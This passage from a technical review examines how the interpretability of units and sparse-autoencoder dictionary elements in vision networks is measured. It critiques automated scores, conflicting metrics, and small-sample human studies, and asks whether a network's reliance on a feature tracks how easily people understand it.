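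Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the two-choice task itself. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how alike two images are. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and a set of reference images E. With q₊ and q₋ for the strongly and weakly activating queries, and E₊ and E₋ for the two panels, the evidence for the correct answer is

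[s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

A formula converts this into a probability of choosing correctly, and the score is the average probability over 20 trials.

For individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the 0.82 or so that a perfect measure would have reached with only about 30 people judging each unit. The researchers also used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants confirmed both predictions. This second test matters more because a measure can fit existing data for the wrong reasons.

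The formula also allows the elimination shortcut. If the images in E₊ resemble both queries equally, the two terms with E₊ cancel, leaving s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋). This is positive whenever the wrong query looks more like the left panel than the correct query does. Human and automated scores can therefore both rise because of the shortcut, so their agreement doesn't show that the automated score measures understanding.

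A high score also doesn't require a learned feature. The units of an untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, and judging by their top images, they seemed to respond largely to colour. People can easily see that nine photographs are all blue, even if the unit that selected them has random weights.

In an exploratory test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used an interpretability score to compare a layer's units with dictionary elements from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. This is the most direct evidence against a general advantage for dictionary elements, but it is not decisive. They had checked the score against people's judgements of units, not of dictionary elements. They also used dictionaries for a whole layer, whereas Colin and colleagues learned ten elements at a time from images chosen for one unit. Either difference could explain why the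 two studies' results conflict. If the second does, people's better understanding of the elements in Colin and colleagues' study may come from how those elements were picked rather than from distributed features as such.

Results for the original units gave some support for superposition. Units in wider convolutional and linear layers tended to score higher, as one would expect if fewer patterns had to share a unit in wider layers. However, width often increases with depth, and depth was also related to the score.

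### Measures that disagree about the same dictionary

A dictionary could also get a high average score by finding the same easy pattern many times. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose measuring this repetition separately. In their first test, a similarity model has to pick the odd image out, which measures how consistent a feature's top images are. A second test compares images across features to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of features covers. A dictionary with a hundred elements for grass could do well on the first test and badly on the second. The May 2026 conference abstract describes the method but reports no comparison between units and dictionary elements.

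In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing measures agree with one another. They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on three image networks and three datasets, and calculated seven measures for each of the 27 combinations. Several describe only properties of the dictionary or its codes, such as how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the activations and how few elements are active at once. Two were meant to capture meaning more directly.

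The first, the monosemanticity score, measures whether the images that activate an element are similar according to another image network. The second, the autointerpretability score, works through language:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a model write a caption for every square.
2. Give a language model the captions and activation levels from five of the element's top images, and ask it to describe what activates the element.
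3. Give a language model that description and the captions from ten other images, half of them random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Every combination reconstructed at least 89% of the variance in the activations, but none had an average autointerpretability score above 0.43, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Autointerpretability scores were not correlated with monosemanticity scores, the other measure of meaning. The combination with the highest monosemanticity score, 0.106, had an autointerpretability score of only 0.16, and the one with the highest autointerpretability score had a monosemanticity score of 0.001.

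Chiaburu and colleagues sensibly conclude that no single measure is enough, but part of the disagreement may come from how they calculated monosemanticity. The formula they give weights the similarity of each pair of images by how strongly both activate the element, then divides the total by the number of pairs in the dataset. Suppose an element is fully active on ten images out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. Even if the ten images are identical, its score is 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. An element can therefore score near zero just because it is rarely active, and sparse autoencoders encourage rare activation. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs instead would avoid this.

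The autointerpretability score has a different weakness, because a dictionary that does well on it may be easier for a language model to describe than for a person to understand. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with people's answers for just two elements, which responded to branches and to water. The language model's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 across the survey images, but with so few images the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model also predicted the activations better than people did, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

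## Whether reliance and interpretability go together

An easily recognised feature helps to explain a classifier only if the classifier depends on it, and researchers shouldn't assume that it does. People could recognise the patterns of Sharma's aircraft elements, but removing any one element barely changed the logit. If reliance and interpretability went together, researchers could study the features they understand and expect those to include the ones the classifier relies on.

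Reliance and interpretability could be linked in several ways. Within one network, the features with the largest effect on the output might also be the ones people recognise most reliably. Both properties might increase from early layers to late ones. Or dictionary elements might help people most in the networks that rely on them most. These are separate claims, because the two properties can be correlated when averaged over layers or networks even if they are not correlated across individual features.

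### Complex features tend to matter less

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, compared how much a ResNet50 relies on each of 10,000 features with how complex the feature is. They used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to learn ten features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the layer just before the logits. That layer has 2,048 units, so there were about five times as many features as units.

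A feature counts as complex here if it becomes available only late in the network. For each layer, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could predict the feature's code from the layer's activations. The result is R², the share of the code's variation that the probe predicts. If the codes are scaled to have a variance of 1, the complexity over n layers is

K = 1 − (R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ²)/n

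Suppose a linear probe predicts a "sky" feature with an R² of 0.8 at each of four layers. The feature's complexity, K, is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the R² values for a "whiskers" feature are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, their average is 0.3 and K is 0.7. K overstates complexity when a layer stores the feature in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The researchers measured reliance as the absolute value of gradient × input, averaged over images. At this layer, ablation to zero would give the same scores.

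After one pass through the training images, there was no clear relationship between a feature's complexity and how much the network relied on it. By the end of training, after 90 passes, the network tended to rely less on complex features than on simple ones. The most important 1% of features had also become simpler during training, meaning that probes could read them from earlier layers.

How often a feature occurs may explain some of this, because an average over all images favours common features over rare ones that have a large effect when present. Fel and colleagues mention frequency as a possible reason why important features become simpler, and it could also contribute to the main trend.

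Features that matter little individually can matter a lot together. For example, a hundred features that each contribute 0.05 to a logit add as much in total as five that each contribute 1. When the researchers progressively removed the most complex features, the network's performance fell noticeably.

The trend also has exceptions. Animal features tended to be complex, possibly because ImageNet has many animal classes that differ only in detail. But the researchers describe them as among the more predictive features, so a feature for a dog's ear could be both complex and important.

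The layer also seems to spread complex features across fewer units than simple ones. When Fel and colleagues hid 10%, 50% or 90% of the layer's units, complex features lost more of their similarity to the activations. Complex features were less important to the network too, but these two trends don't guarantee that the network relies most on widely spread features. The analysis also compared dictionary elements only with one another, not with single units.

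### Simple does not mean understandable

This ResNet50 relies mainly on simple features, but people may not be able to recognise them. K measures simplicity by how early a linear probe can recover a feature. For example, a feature could add up arbitrary amounts of red, green and blue from the four corners of the picture. If the network carried that sum through all its layers, the feature would count as very simple, though few people could say what its top images had in common.

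Complex features can be as easy to name as simple ones. Fel and colleagues grouped the 10,000 features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simplest included grass, sky, lines and blurred backgrounds, while the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. However, the researchers chose these names themselves, based on synthetic images for whole clusters, and did not test whether other people could recognise the individual features.

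The human experiments on ResNet50 suggest that complex features need not be harder to understand. People recognised dictionary elements from later layers somewhat more reliably than those from earlier layers, and complex features become available only in later layers. This evidence is weak because later layers also contain simple features, such as colour, which ResNet50's shortcut connections carry almost unchanged from early blocks to the end of the network.

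### A clear description with an inconsistent effect

Studies of language models have found that even when an SAE element has a clear description of what activates it, its effect on the output can be weak or unexpected. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined how removing the same element can have different effects in different prompts.

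They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 elements, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. For each prompt that activated an element, they removed the element and recorded the change in the logits of all possible next words. They measured this change against the SAE's reconstruction with no element removed, so that reconstruction errors didn't affect the result. They then compared the changes across prompts by cosine similarity. If an element helps the model copy a word from the prompt, removing it may lower only the logit for "apple" in one prompt and only the logit for "car" in another. The cosine similarity of these two changes is 0, even if both are large.

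Most of the elements that Hoang and colleagues tested help determine which country the model associates with a city. Of the 10,632 that were active in enough prompts, only 25 had effects that pointed in one consistent direction, even though the relevant facts don't change from prompt to prompt. Another 2,032, or 19%, had effects that varied mainly within a few directions. More than half fitted none of the patterns that the researchers tested for.

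A model can rely strongly on elements whose effects are inconsistent. In another task, the model had to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, and nine elements from one SAE were active in nearly all the prompts. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity reduced it only to 93.6% on average. Yet none of the nine elements the model relied on had a consistent direction of effect.

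This shows that the output's dependence on a feature may have no single value, even after a researcher has chosen a measure. It doesn't show whether understandable features are more or less consistent than others, because the study didn't score how easily people understood each element. The study also covers only one layer of one model, with at most 64 prompts per element.

Averaging an element's signed effects can hide how much a network uses it. An element might raise the logit for "dog" by 3 on half the images and lower it by 3 on the other half, which gives an average of zero. This can happen in earlier layers, where the effect passes through further nonlinear steps and can change direction. It can't happen in the layer just before the logits, because only the element's code changes from image to image there, so removing the element always changes the logits in the same direction. The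 10,000 features of Fel and colleagues' ResNet50 are in this layer.

### Two trends with depth

The 2024 version of *Local vs distributed representations* reported that the advantage of dictionary elements over units grew in deeper layers of ResNet50, both in the ablation test and in human accuracy. These parallel trends don't show that elements are easier to understand because the network relies on them more, since the two advantages may occur in different features. The following example uses four invented pairs, each with a unit and an element from the same layer.

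| Layer | Pair | Element's advantage in reliance | Element's advantage in human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 1 | 4 points |
| Early | B | 3 | 2 points |
| Late | C | 5 | 10 points |
| Late | D | 7 | 8 points |

The average reliance advantage rises from 2 in the early layer to 6 in the late layer, and the average accuracy advantage rises from 3 points to 9. But within each layer, the pair with the larger reliance advantage has the smaller accuracy advantage. A researcher who chose the late-layer element that the network relied on more would be choosing the worse one for a human reader.

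Depth could produce both trends. Many properties change between the first layers and the last, including the number of channels, the size of the region each unit responds to, and the number of steps left before the logits. Any two properties that increase steadily with depth will appear related. The reliance comparison also divided the network into only four groups of layers.

The two-choice task may also be easier for units in late layers, because they respond more to particular classes, which makes the wrong answer easier to eliminate. When the researchers matched the semantic categories of the photographs, accuracy for units dropped sharply in the last group of layers but changed little in the other groups. The larger advantage of elements in the last group may therefore partly reflect the loss of this shortcut. However, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between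 the experiments with and without matching.

The same study contains the data for a better test, because each of the 80 pairs has a reliance score and a human accuracy score for both partners. One could take the differences in reliance and accuracy between the partners, subtract the layer group's average from each, and correlate the results. With 80 pairs, a correlation of about 0.22 would be significant, but the human scores are noisy, so the test could easily miss a weak link. About 35 people judged each feature in the first experiment, which gives an accuracy of 80% a margin of error of around 13 points.

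Even the parallel between the layer trends is less secure than it was in 2024. The trend in reliance comes from ablation, and the 2026 version, which used gradient × input, found no significant average advantage for ResNet50's elements.

### ResNet50 and VGG16 change places

The 2026 version also made it possible to compare two networks. The numbers below are the differences in reliance and the human accuracies from the experiments that controlled for semantic category.

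| | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, single units | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Human accuracy, dictionary elements | 85.1% | 81.5% |
| Gain from using elements | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Elements' advantage in gradient × input | 0.0002 (not significant) | 0.002 (p = 0.001) |

With single units, VGG16 scored slightly higher than ResNet50, but the difference wasn't significant. With dictionary elements, ResNet50 led by 3.6 points, more than the combined margin of error of about 2 points. A researcher who tested only units would have concluded that the two networks were equally interpretable. The results may differ because superposition obscures more of ResNet50's patterns, which would fit its lower axis-alignment scores.

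Answering by elimination could still explain some of this lead. In the chance-level control, ResNet50's baseline was more than 6 points higher than a vision transformer's, but the control did not include VGG16 or dictionary elements.

The gains in interpretability don't follow reliance. ResNet50 gained about twice as much as VGG16 from the change of basis, yet only VGG16's elements had a significant advantage in reliance. The 4.5-point difference between the gains is larger than its margin of error of about 3 points, so it is probably real for these particular features. If elements were easier to understand because the network relied on them more, we would expect VGG16 to gain more.

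This is only weak evidence against a link between reliance and interpretability. With two networks, the order of the gains either matches the order of the reliance differences or reverses it, and the two outcomes would be equally likely if there were no link. The networks' logits also differ in scale, so even the tenfold difference in gradient × input, between 0.0002 and 0.002, is hard to interpret.

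### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues compared more networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the May 2026 study in which people clicked where they thought a feature would be active and described it in words. Two of the six networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

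The table gives the median scores. The researchers treat 50 as chance for the clicks. An image-and-text model scored the descriptions. Chance for these is about 0.19, and the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

| Network | Clicks | Same clicks, second heatmap method | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 |
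| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 |

The networks trained on labels did best on both tasks, but ViT-S's lead on the click task depends on which method produces the heatmaps. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second method, ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B stayed ahead of all four foundation models, three of which share its basic architecture and patch size. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the second-lowest description score.

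Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on other tasks. For ImageNet accuracy, the rank correlation was −0.48 with the click scores and −0.60 with the description scores. For segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), the correlations were −0.54 and −0.77. For a test of whether a network can tell which parts of an image belong to the same object, both were close to zero.

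Six networks are too few to support the conclusion that greater capability does not make networks less interpretable. By the study's method of calculating p-values, a correlation across six networks has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. If the true correlation were −0.6, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. A substantial trade-off between capability and interpretability therefore remains possible, although the results don't establish one.

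Interpretability did correlate with spatial locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is confined to a small part of the image. The correlation was 0.91 for the clicks (p = 0.011) and 0.99 for how well the descriptions fitted the images. Colin and colleagues suggest that people can look at something specific, such as an object part, when the activation is compact, but have to guess what the active regions share when it is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on the clicks than DINOv2.

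The click scoring alone is unlikely to have created this correlation. Random clicks score lower on average when activation is confined to one small spot, so the scoring put networks with compact features at a disadvantage.

With only six networks, a correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. The researchers also reported more than 30 correlations between interpretability and various properties of the networks, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. A second measure of locality, based on how well the heatmaps compress as image files, correlated more weakly with the click scores (−0.64, p = 0.17). The sign is negative because more compact activation makes a smaller file. These are averages over whole networks, so they don't show that compact features are easier to understand within any one network, just as the two trends with depth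 don't show a link between individual features.

Spatial locality is also easy to confuse with local coding, especially because the researchers measured it with the Hoyer formula that the ResNet50 and VGG16 study used for axis-alignment. The formula takes an element's weights on the units of a layer when it measures axis-alignment, and the pixel values of a heatmap when it measures spatial locality. A single unit that responds to grass has the maximum axis-alignment of 1, but its activation may cover a whole lawn, while an element spread over 200 units may respond only to a bird's eye. All the features in the spatial locality study were SAE elements, so the correlation is not evidence for interpreting single units.

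The study also can't show whether people understand a feature better when the network relies on it more. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each network and, for a shared set of images, tested only the elements with the highest gradient × input. This helps make the comparison between networks fair, because the features tested play a similar part in classifying the same images. But it leaves out the features that contribute little. If people score 80 on the important features of CLIP, they might score 60 or 90 on the unimportant ones. For the four foundation models, the scores measure importance to the classifier that the researchers added, since these models don't come with an ImageNet classifier.

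A researcher could test the link directly by giving people the same two tasks with elements from the full range of importance in one classifier, or with the ten elements learned for each unit in *Local vs distributed representations*. The researchers considered testing the most important of the ten, but decided that this would favour the dictionary, because they hadn't chosen the units for importance. If people saw the most and the least important of the ten, the comparison would use one layer and one set of images, so depth could not explain a difference in accuracy.
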